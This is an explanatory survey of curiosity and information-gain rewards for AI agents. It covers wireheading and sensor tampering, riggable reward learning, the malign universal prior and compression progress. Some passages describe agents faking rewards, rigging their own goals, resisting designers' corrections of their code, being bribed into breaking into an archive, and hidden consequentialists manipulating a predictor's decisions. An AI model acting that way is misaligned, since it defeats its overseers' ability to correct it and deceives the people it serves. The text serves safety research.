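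The knowledge-seeking agent does not become a pure survival agent, because keeping its code intact does not guarantee that it will learn anything. But it needs intact code to choose informative actions, and Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it more timid. The agent therefore also has a reason to prevent a designer from correcting its code in a way that would reduce its future learning, though Ring and Orseau do not discuss this.

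### Treating reward as evidence

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box but does no useful work. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to keep the convenience of a task reward without the incentive to fake it. Their agent treats the reward as evidence about what a human principal wants. It tries to maximise the principal's true utility, a number that depends on the state of the world.

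Their chess example shows that this change is not enough by itself. In it, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and is unsure which of two utility functions is the principal's.

| Outcome | Value under u₁ (weight 2/3) | Value under u₂ (weight 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at 1. Only u₂ assigns a loss the value 1, so the agent becomes certain that u₂ is correct and values its loss at 1. It has produced its own evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, such an agent is equivalent to an ordinary reward-seeking one.

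Their constraint compares two probabilities. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the total weight of the utility functions that give state s the value r. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. Fixing the sensor at 1 and losing fails this test, because the agent is certain to observe a 1, but the utility functions that give a loss a value of 1 have a weight of only 1/3. Losing with an intact sensor passes the test, but its value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The agent therefore prefers the neutral position.

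Under the constraint, the expected weight of each utility function after the reward arrives equals its current weight. A learner that applies Bayes' rule correctly has this property automatically. The unconstrained agent lacks it because it treats a reward reading that it set itself as if the principal had sent it, much like the predictor that treated its own button presses as evidence.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

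- The two probabilities agree in every state where the sensor is intact.
- At least one available action passes the test.
- The sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with it.
- The agent takes a single action and receives a single reward.

Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions as an open problem. They also note that the theorem removes the agent's incentive to tamper but does not rule out accidents or tampering by someone else. Another weakness is that the class of utility functions can include one that values whatever the sensor reports. This function agrees with every reward the agent could observe, so no evidence counts against it, and an agent that gives it enough weight will want to tamper. The designer has to exclude such functions or give them very little weight.

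Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The reward-seeking agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum. The constrained agent calculated its weights for ten utility functions from two states that the designers knew to be undisturbed. Under most model settings, the constraint allowed it to choose only states with an intact sensor. This confirms the calculation, but the agent only picked a state from a list, so the test provides little evidence about sensors in a complicated world.

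### Learning a goal without steering it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to maximise while they act. It calls the learning process unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the expected result. Uninfluenceable is a stronger property, which requires the process to reveal only facts about the environment that the agent's actions don't affect.

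In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. The child's beliefs about the parents determine what kind of process this is:

- If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is unriggable, but the choice of parent can still change the answer.
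- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a career by picking a parent, and the process is riggable.

An agent with a riggable process may accept a loss under every goal it is considering. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because it would get 9 after asking her and only 1 after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under every goal.

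An unriggable process can still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a coin flip decides which colour a chess program plays, and the program is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the flip, the program can reverse the goal, so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one that has to win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

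The remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent cannot affect. An agent told to maximise whatever someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If its goal is instead to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, forging a note does not help it learn the answer. This resembles Armstrong's earlier proposal to score forecasts that nobody reads.

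Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy in a small grid in which an agent could walk to the father, the mother, some money or a stethoscope. The counterfactual agent treated the mother's answer as correct, because the default policy was to walk to her. The other agent accepted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The table shows both agents' expected rewards, measured by the mother's standard.

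| What the agent knows about the answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its reward | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

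The second row is the most worrying because the agent knows what the parents would say, yet it gives the banker's goal a probability of one half as long as it avoids asking them.

The theory assumes a fixed number of steps and an agent that knows how its actions, the environment and the learned goal are connected. It also requires precise definitions of terms such as "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. This is a serious limitation, since designers usually let an agent learn its goal because they expect to correct it later.

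### Paying an agent in information

Whoever hands out a task reward controls the agent that works for it. Nobody hands out an information-seeking agent's reward, but someone may still control what the agent can learn. The definition of the agent's reward suggests how much power this gives them, although what follows is an inference, not a theorem or an experimental result.

Suppose an archivist offers to reveal 2 bits of information on the fifth step if the agent spends the first four sorting files, which teaches it nothing. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, so the offer is worth 2 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.31 bits. If the agent could instead learn 0.2 bits per step by exploring freely, the five steps would be worth about 0.82 bits. The agent therefore accepts the offer if it thinks the probability that the archivist will keep the promise is above about 0.62. An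 archivist with a monopoly on some subject could get the agent to do almost any task that does not reduce its later learning too much.

Rewarding the agent with new information works only while there are facts it hasn't learned. Rationing those facts also gives the agent a reason to break into the archive. If the archivist has 100 bits and reveals one every ten steps, the whole supply is worth about 0.54 bits to the agent, because most of it arrives so late. A break-in might take 20 steps and reveal all 100 bits at once. Even with a 5 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.61 bits, so the agent would choose it even if failure meant losing the entire supply.

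An archivist who ran out of facts might try to make new ones by flipping a coin a million times and selling the results one at a time. This works if the agent has a separate hypothesis for every possible list of results, because each result then refutes half of the lists. If the agent has only a single hypothesis, that the results come from a fair coin, they are worth nothing. The agent makes the same predictions in both cases. The universal prior gives most of its weight to the short coin-flip hypothesis, so the trick should not earn much there. Anyone with a coin could pay an entropy-seeking agent forever. (Encrypted data can similarly inflate a progress reward.)

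The archivist can also influence what the agent believes by choosing which true facts to reveal. Suppose he uses the mineral detector ten times and shows the agent three readings, all for the first mineral. If the agent thinks these are the only readings, it gives that mineral a probability of 0.985. If it knows that he took ten readings and always shows three for the first mineral when he has them, the correct probability is only 0.76. The agent needs hypotheses about how the archivist chooses what to show, because an information-gain reward does not protect it from this kind of selection.

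### Agents inside the hypotheses

Solomonoff's universal prior includes programs that simulate entire universes. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings inside such a simulation could try to influence anyone who uses the prior to make decisions. He calls these beings consequentialists because they act to bring about outcomes they prefer.

Simple laws of physics take few bits to write down, and the universal prior does not penalise a program for running a long time, so intelligent life might evolve inside a short program. These beings could discover that their universe is simple and conclude that the program's output has a noticeable weight in the universal prior. They could then make the output imitate the data that people elsewhere feed into their predictors. As long as the imitation is accurate, Bayes' rule doesn't reduce the program's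 weight relative to the correct hypothesis. At an important moment, they could change the output to bring about a decision they want.

The honest hypothesis could need more bits than the manipulated one, even though it involves no aliens, because it has to specify the laws of physics, one particular camera on one particular planet, and how to read the camera's data. As an invented example, suppose the physics takes 100 bits and the camera another 300. A program with consequentialists might need 100 bits for its physics, 30 for a way to read its output, and 50 for their choice to imitate this camera. That makes 180 bits against 400, so the manipulated hypothesis would have 2²²⁰ times the weight. If their choice took 300 bits instead, the honest hypothesis would have 2³⁰ times the weight. No one knows the real figures. Christiano thought the choice would take few bits, because the consequentialists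 would concentrate on data that someone is using to make important decisions, while the honest program can't narrow the options this way.

The bounds on prediction error imply that the manipulators can cause only a limited number of serious errors, but one might be enough. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who use a predictor to find out what someone in a sealed room will write after a year of thought. If they act on the prediction immediately, they will not discover any error until a year later.

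*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the consequentialists cannot know what their program outputs. In the standard setup, a Turing machine computes on work tapes and writes its results on a separate output tape, which has no effect on the computation, so consequentialists living on the work tapes never see the output. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0. In an example with 80 output instructions, each with three possible settings, they would have no evidence for choosing among the 3⁸⁰ possibilities. If they think someone is running their program because its output has been accurate, their safest course is to change nothing.

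Christiano replied that they do not need certainty. They could send the same message in many ways at once, for example through extreme physical experiments or huge structures, and so control the output under many different rules. He concedes that this would cover only a tiny fraction of all possible rules, but he thinks the rules that read one ordinary camera on Earth are a much smaller fraction. The two sides disagree about the relative size of these fractions, and neither has calculated them.

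*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a different objection. Beings inside a program can influence the universal prior, but they cannot predict how it will be used, because it is not computable and they can neither compute it nor simulate someone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they would have little influence on it. A practical method would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a whole universe to produce a few bits is very slow.

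One commenter answered that manipulation does not require a full simulation, just as an expert on a government panel can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist replied that small approximation errors might matter a great deal here, because the beings reason about a prior that contains their own program. This objection seems strongest against agents that people could build, since these must limit computing time.

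In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) suggests that the problem is not specific to Solomonoff's prior. He imagines a president asking a superintelligent adviser whether to go to war with aliens. Ordinary reasoning favours war, but the adviser reasons that simulations of such moments take few resources to run, so it is probably in one. Its advice may then depend on what the simulators want. Any predictor that takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation could reason this way.

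In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains why he stopped dismissing the argument. Solomonoff's predictor does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It treats observations from inside a star as no less natural than observations from a robot's camera, so the correct hypothesis needs extra bits to specify the robot. A hypothesis in which the observations come from simulators who care only about decision-makers does not need most of those bits.

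Wyeth also says the argument requires the simulators to live in a simple universe that produces intelligent life fairly early and has enormous computing power, and to care about influencing other universes. He adds that important moments have to be easy to describe, and such moments become rarer over time, so the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is intervening. In a reply that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai says that simulators could stop each simulation after intervening and start again from an untouched copy, so their weight would not fall as the real observations accumulate. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

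A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed considering only programs below a fixed length and running time, which keeps a version of the error bound. Another replied that such a limit would probably exclude programs that simulate our universe, because they need a huge amount of computation. The predictor might then rely on a program that is itself an efficient predictor, possibly with goals of its own.

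The dispute is unresolved, but if such hypotheses have enough weight, an information-seeking agent could be bribed with the prospect of information. This too is an inference from the definition of its reward. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 predicts that pulling a lever will reveal 100 unknown bits in a single percept, and all other hypotheses predict that nothing will happen. The expected gain from pulling the lever is about 1.08 bits, more than twice that of pressing button C for the first time. If nothing happens, the hypothesis is refuted, but another might make the same prediction about the next pull. A prior of finite entropy limits how often this can work, as it limits BayesExp's bursts of exploration, but the universal prior sets no such limit.

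## Replacing the ideal predictor with one that can be built

The ideal agents update a mixture over every computable hypothesis and plan over every possible future. A real machine needs a predictor it can store and train, such as a neural network. Such a predictor can fail to detect a pattern in data it already has, then find it later by computing for longer. An ideal Bayesian learner never does this, because its beliefs change only when a percept arrives. Surprise and information gain, as defined so far, also reward the agent percept by percept, so they don't reward this kind of learning.

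### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes a reward for limited learners. If a predictor gives a percept probability p, it can encode that percept in about −log₂ p bits. The total surprise of a history is therefore also the length of its compressed version, and a better predictor makes it shorter. The agent earns the bits it saves:

reward = C(old predictor, history) − C(new predictor, history)

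C is the number of bits a predictor needs to encode the history. Both predictors must encode the same history, because otherwise the growth of the data would hide the improvement.

Two processes run side by side. The controller, which chooses the actions, repeats these steps:

1. Choose an action on the basis of the history.
2. Store the percept.
3. Collect any reward that the compressor has sent, and record zero if there is none.
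4. Adjust the policy to increase expected future reward.

Meanwhile, the compressor repeats its own steps:

1. Copy the history so far.
2. Count the bits that the current predictor needs to encode it.
3. Train the predictor on it.
4. Count the bits again with the improved predictor.
5. Send the difference to the controller as a reward.

Suppose a network has recorded 100 presses of each of three buttons. Button A always shows 0, which the network already predicts correctly. Button B shows the result of a fair coin flip. A new button, D, alternates between 0 and 1. At first, the network gives each of D's bits a probability of one half. After one round of training it gives the correct bit a probability of 0.9, and after a second round 0.99.

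| Button | Bits before training | Bits after round 1 | Bits after round 2 | Total reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 100 | 15.2 | 1.45 | 98.55 |

Before training, B and D are equally surprising, so a surprise reward would be the same for both. The agent gets a progress reward only for D, and that reward is largest while the network is improving fastest.

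The count should include the bits needed to describe the predictor itself. Otherwise, a predictor that memorised the 100 coin flips could encode them in almost no bits, and the agent would earn 100 bits of reward for learning noise. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) therefore include the predictor's length in the total. Memorising 100 random flips makes the predictor about 100 bits longer, so the total stays about the same. The rule "alternate" takes only a few bits to describe, however many presses it covers.

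The reward also covers discoveries that need no new data. Schmidhuber's example is π, whose digits look random to a simple statistical learner although a short program computes them all. Storing a million digits takes about 3.32 million bits, and an agent that found the program would save nearly all of those bits without making another observation.

The drawback is that training and recounting may delay a reward by many steps, so the controller has to work out which of its past actions led to it. Schmidhuber also assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

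### The encryption objection

Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit as a goal that would lead an AI to do science and make art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected from the audience that the agent would make more compression progress by building a device that encrypts simple streams of 1s and 0s with a secret key and then reveals the key.

Suppose the device draws a 128-bit key at random and uses it to generate 1,000 bits. A limited learner can't distinguish them from coin flips, so it needs 1,000 bits to store them. When the device reveals the key, the learner can replace the stream with the key and a reference to the generator, which it knows from earlier rounds, and save about 870 bits. Each new key brings another 870 bits of reward, so one round per second would bring about 75 million bits a day. This works only if the agent doesn't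 know the key in advance, since otherwise it would compress the stream immediately.

An ideal universal predictor would gain little from the device. By dominance, its total surprise over the stream is at most about 128 bits plus a constant for the length of the generator. After roughly the first 128 bits, only one key still fits, so the predictor can compute the rest of the stream and learns nothing when the device reveals the key. Each new key still surprises it, but its information gain is zero if it treats the keys as coin flips inside a device it already understands.

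Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits a similar objection to Steve Rayhawk and examines when it holds. Rayhawk's stream has 2ⁿ bits, generated from a seed of n bits. If running time doesn't count against a description, the agent can compress the stream without being told the seed. It stores roughly the first n bits and a program that tries every seed until one reproduces them. This description is about as short as the seed itself.

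Another of Schmidhuber's measures adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so halving the time lowers the total by one bit. Looks calculates that the seed then saves at most about log₂ n bits, which is 7 bits for a 128-bit seed. The saving is this small because any program that prints such a long stream must run for a very long time. For a stream of only 1,000 bits, the same arithmetic gives a total of about 263 bits for the search program and 138 for the program with the key, so the agent would still gain about 125 bits per round.

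Looks concedes that the objection applies to the limited agents that compression progress is meant for. At a billion billion keys per second, trying all 128-bit keys would take about ten trillion years. He proposes weighting the data by importance, giving no weight to such streams and more to books or human faces. This could work, but the designer would have to specify which data matter, just as she had to supply preferences to get a prediction-seeking agent out of its dark room.

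Herrmann and Schmidhuber's newer account still seems open to the objection. They consider a new object most interesting when it allows shorter descriptions of what the system has already stored, or when the stored data make the object much easier to describe. A revealed key meets the first condition because it allows a shorter description of the encrypted stream.

### Predicting progress in advance

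An agent finds out its compression progress only after training, but a system that has to choose what to study next needs an estimate beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain that such estimates are hard to learn because the correct estimate changes as the system learns, each measurement may require a full training run, and it is difficult to tell which examples caused the improvement.

They ask whether the pattern of past progress can help. A description of some data can consist of a model and the details the model leaves out. As the models become more complex, the total length of the description stays the same for a while, then drops when a model captures new structure. If the last drop came at a model complexity of m bits and the search has now reached t bits, the stagnation length is t − m.

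Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, if the data come from the universal prior, the probability of another drop is about

2^(−(t − m))

up to a factor that depends on the length of the data. Leaving that factor aside, 10 bits of stagnation reduce the probability to about one in a thousand and 20 bits to one in a million. The size of earlier drops hardly matters. Many practical methods do the opposite and favour tasks with the largest recent improvement.

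The same exponential rule holds for a prior that depends only on the length of the data, but the expected further progress is greater under the universal prior. If the current description is 100 bits longer than t, another drop is about 99 times as likely, and the expected saving is about 2,475 times as large. Under a prior that penalises running time, the expected further progress is close to zero. So the designer's choice of prior affects when the agent should give up.

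Experiments on three simple computing systems, including the cellular automaton Rule 110, agreed with these trends. However, the link to actual computing time is weak. The theory converts model complexity into time using the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any computable function, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that most of the running times involved are physically impossible.

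### Knowledge-seeking agents in a small maze

A designer can also keep the ideal agents' rewards and simplify their hypotheses and planning. Aslanides and colleagues did this with the AIXIjs software in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. The agent starts in a corner and observes only which neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for each move and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile, the dispenser, gives 100 points with probability 0.75 and otherwise looks like an empty tile.

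Listing every possible maze is infeasible, since even a 6-by-6 grid with two kinds of tile allows about 70 billion layouts. Aslanides and colleagues therefore used two smaller models. In the first, the agent knows the map and is uncertain only about which tile is the dispenser. In the second, it must also learn the map, and it keeps a separate estimate for each tile.

Planning must also be approximated, so the agents looked only six steps ahead. At each step they used Monte Carlo tree search to sample 600 possible futures, concentrating on actions that looked promising or that they had rarely tried.

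In one experiment, a noisy tile next to the starting position produced random percepts from such a large set that each had a very low probability. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the tile and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent ignored the noise and explored normally. The theory predicts this difference, and the experiment confirms that it remains when planning is crude.

Each agent had 50 runs of 200 steps in the ordinary maze. The table gives the average percentage of reachable tiles it visited, with one standard deviation.

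| Agent | Knows the map | Has to learn the map |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Entropy-seeking, Square version | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking, Shannon version | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

All three agents explored more when they had more to learn. An information-seeking agent that knows the map has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser, so it then walks at random. The entropy-seeking agents stay at the dispenser because its random rewards are the only remaining source of surprise.

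The Shannon version probably did worse than the Square version because of the planner. To compare actions, the planner divides their estimated values by the horizon times the range of possible rewards, then adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. Surprise has no upper limit, so the experimenters set one of 1,000 bits. With a horizon of six steps, an extra bit of surprise raises an action's score by only 1/6,000, while the bonus for an action with 120 of the 600 samples is about 0.33 at the usual setting. The planner therefore spreads its samples almost evenly and does little to improve on promising plans.

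In the first model, both entropy-seeking agents collected more points than AIξ, the agent whose goal was to collect points. They benefited because the noisiest tile happened to be the one that gave points. But AIξ had the same hypotheses and prior, so with exact planning it should have done at least as well on average. Giving AIξ more samples did not remove the gap, and its cause remains unknown. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which agents noise can trap than about how well each agent performs.

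Thompson sampling, which is asymptotically optimal in theory, did worse than AIξ here. Each hypothesis it draws places the dispenser on a particular tile, so the agent goes there and waits until it is time to draw again, even though four steps without a reward already make that hypothesis very unlikely. A real dispenser would fail four times in a row only 0.4 per cent of the time. If the tile is more than six steps away, the reward is also beyond the agent's planning horizon. Thompson sampling needs less computation, however, and the gap narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents the same computing time instead of the same number of samples.

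### Curiosity with neural networks

Larger environments require predictors that learn from raw data. Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, used a neural network to predict and earned reward in proportion to the network's errors. He assumed the network would improve wherever its errors were large. This assumption fails when there is noise, because training can't reduce the errors that noise causes.

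Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, because an agent with this reward can keep watching a screen of static indefinitely. Burda and co-authors reported the failure again in 2018 for agents that used prediction error as a curiosity reward. A pattern too complex for the predictor has the same effect as noise.

In Schmidhuber's 1991 version, a second network learned to predict how much the first would change. Noise produced large errors but little lasting change in the first network, and the second could learn to predict this. The 1995 version rewarded information gain.

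In 1997 Schmidhuber replaced the networks with two competing programs. Each could propose an experiment and bet on the result, and the other could accept the bet by predicting a different result. The winner took the loser's stake, so a program could profit reliably only from a regularity that its opponent had not learned. He reports that curiosity rewards helped agents collect external reward faster in some of these early experiments.

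Information gain is hard to calculate for a neural network, because an ordinary network has a single setting of its weights rather than a probability distribution over possible settings. VIME (variational information maximizing exploration), a method from 2016, approximates such a distribution and rewards the agent for changes in it. In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues observed that leading systems still explored mainly by acting at random some of the time, and they listed VIME as one of the few exceptions.

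A simpler approximation is to train several networks and reward the agent for percepts on which their predictions differ. Suppose five networks give a 1 from button C probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. If the designer treats them as equally likely hypotheses, the expected information gain is 0.19 bits. Once the agent has pressed C and trained the networks on the result, their predictions agree and the reward disappears. The same happens with coin B as all five predictions approach 0.5.

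The method works only if the networks disagree about what they haven't yet learned. If all five make the same mistake, they agree, and the agent has no reason to investigate. A Bayesian mixture has a similar problem when it is missing a hypothesis.

Berseth and co-authors did the opposite, rewarding agents for avoiding surprise. This can produce useful behaviour in an unstable environment. Suppose a pile of blocks falls into one of 16 equally likely arrangements at every step unless the agent repairs it. If the agent does nothing, it receives 4 bits of surprise per step. If repairs keep the pile in one arrangement 90 per cent of the time, the average surprise is about 0.86 bits, so the agent learns to repair it. The reward works only because the agent cannot avoid surprise by retreating to a dark room where nothing changes.

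### Scoring and informing language models

A language model can state how likely its answer is to be right, so a designer can train it with a scoring rule, as Damani and co-authors did in 2025. Suppose the model earns 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier loss of its stated confidence. If it gives its answer a probability p of being right and says so, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The model therefore does best if it chooses the answer it considers most likely and reports its confidence honestly.

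The logarithmic score is also proper, but it would create a bad incentive here. If p is 0.3, the expected reward for a correct answer is 0.3 and the expected log score is −0.88, for a total of −0.58. The model could earn 0 by giving an absurd answer and stating that it is certainly wrong, so it would prefer the absurd answer to any answer that it believes with a probability below about 0.77. A proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting its confidence honestly, but the model can still choose an answer whose correctness is easier to predict.

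Models that reason or search before they answer allow a reward at each step. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a chain of reasoning by how many bits someone would need to specify the correct answer, given the reasoning so far. A useful step reduces this number. A designer could pay the model for the reduction:

reward = log₂ p(correct answer after the step) − log₂ p(correct answer before it)

A reading from the mineral detector that is right 80 per cent of the time changes the probability of the true mineral from 0.5 to 0.8 in four cases out of five and to 0.2 in the fifth. The average reward is 0.278 bits, which equals the expected information gain from one reading.

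Over several steps, the rewards add up to the final log score minus the initial one. The model therefore can't increase its expected reward by becoming more confident without evidence. If it raises its probability for one of two answers from 0.5 to 0.9 this way, it gains 0.85 bits if that answer is correct and loses 2.32 if it is wrong, an average loss of 0.74 bits. But someone has to know the correct answer to calculate the reward, so the method again depends on a teacher.

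Without a teacher, a model could generate its own training material. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that naively training a model on its own output makes it deteriorate, a problem called model collapse, so the system needs a way to select material it can learn from. One existing method asks a language model which tasks look interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber report that this works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. The language model has learned what humans find interesting, which may differ from what would improve the system, and it is not especially good at predicting what it could still learn.

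### Rewarding agents that keep adapting

An information-seeking agent loses its reward as it learns its environment. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a real agent will never finish learning, because the world is always larger than the agent. The paper models the agent as a finite part of a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that can simulate any computer program. An agent built from some of these cells has limited memory, so it cannot produce some sequences of behaviour.

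Their reward, interactivity, compares two description lengths for the agent's future behaviour, including what it receives and what it does:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

The second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour given the past as input. Three examples of what an agent could do over the next 1,000 steps, with one bit per step, show what the formula rewards.

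| Behaviour | K(future) | K(future given past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only 0s | a few bits | a few bits | about 0 |
| Output new coin flips | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 0 |
| Repeat 1,000 coin flips from the past | about 1,000 | a few bits | about 1,000 |

Interactivity is high when behaviour is complex but predictable from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits how much interactivity it can achieve. By this formula, however, an agent could achieve high interactivity by storing one random string and repeating it forever, without learning anything new.

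The version they use in practice closes this gap. It compares a predictor that goes on learning with a copy whose learning has stopped:

reward = Σ (error of frozen copy)² − Σ (error of learning predictor)²

If the frozen copy has squared errors of 4, 9 and 16 over three steps and the learning predictor has an error of 1 at each, the reward is 29 − 3 = 26. If the predictor already predicts a string perfectly, both errors are zero, so the reward is zero. The reward for random noise is also zero on average, because learning doesn't help to predict it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this reward is suboptimal if it stops learning. Unlike Schmidhuber's reward, which tests an improved predictor on old data, this one tests it on future data.

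They tested the reward on agents that observed only their own actions. A deep linear network policy, whose layers only multiply and add, sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave. Deeper networks achieved much more interactivity, and wider ones slightly more. A policy with ReLU units, which are simple nonlinear units common in modern networks, soon collapsed and produced no predictable pattern.

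The test shows which networks can keep adapting, but it provides little evidence about exploration because there was no outside world to explore. The successful agent generated its own learnable material, which recalls Yudkowsky's objection. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest using interactivity as an additional reward in ordinary environments, but the agent would then need to model its environment or estimate its future interactivity directly.

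### Which guarantees survive

The bound on surprise still holds if the agent keeps a mixture of hypotheses and updates it exactly. With 100 equally weighted hypotheses, as in the maze with a known map, the mixture's total surprise exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, however badly the agent plans. The proof does not apply to an ordinary neural network, which has no prior weights over a fixed set of hypotheses.

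An agent that can calculate its information gain accurately also remains indifferent to known noise, as the noisy tile in the maze showed. An agent that relies on several networks becomes indifferent only gradually. If each network estimates a fair coin's probability of heads from its own n flips, the variance between their estimates is about 0.25/n, or 0.025 after 10 flips and 0.00025 after 1,000. The agent therefore gets some reward from the coin at first, but less and less over time.

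The guarantee of off-policy prediction is harder to keep because its proof works only if the agent follows a nearly optimal policy for learning. An agent that plans six steps ahead may expect no gain when the nearest unexplored tile is seven steps away. An agent that plans from a sample of futures can also miss an experiment within its horizon. The designer usually has no bound on how much information the agent is missing.

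The limit on total reward changes too. An ideal information-seeking agent can expect a total reward of at most the entropy of its prior. Compression progress on a fixed history has a similar limit, because the agent can't save more bits than its first predictor needed to encode it. But an agent that acts can always record more data, so it can keep raising the limit with streams that look random to it, as long as it can get the keys later.
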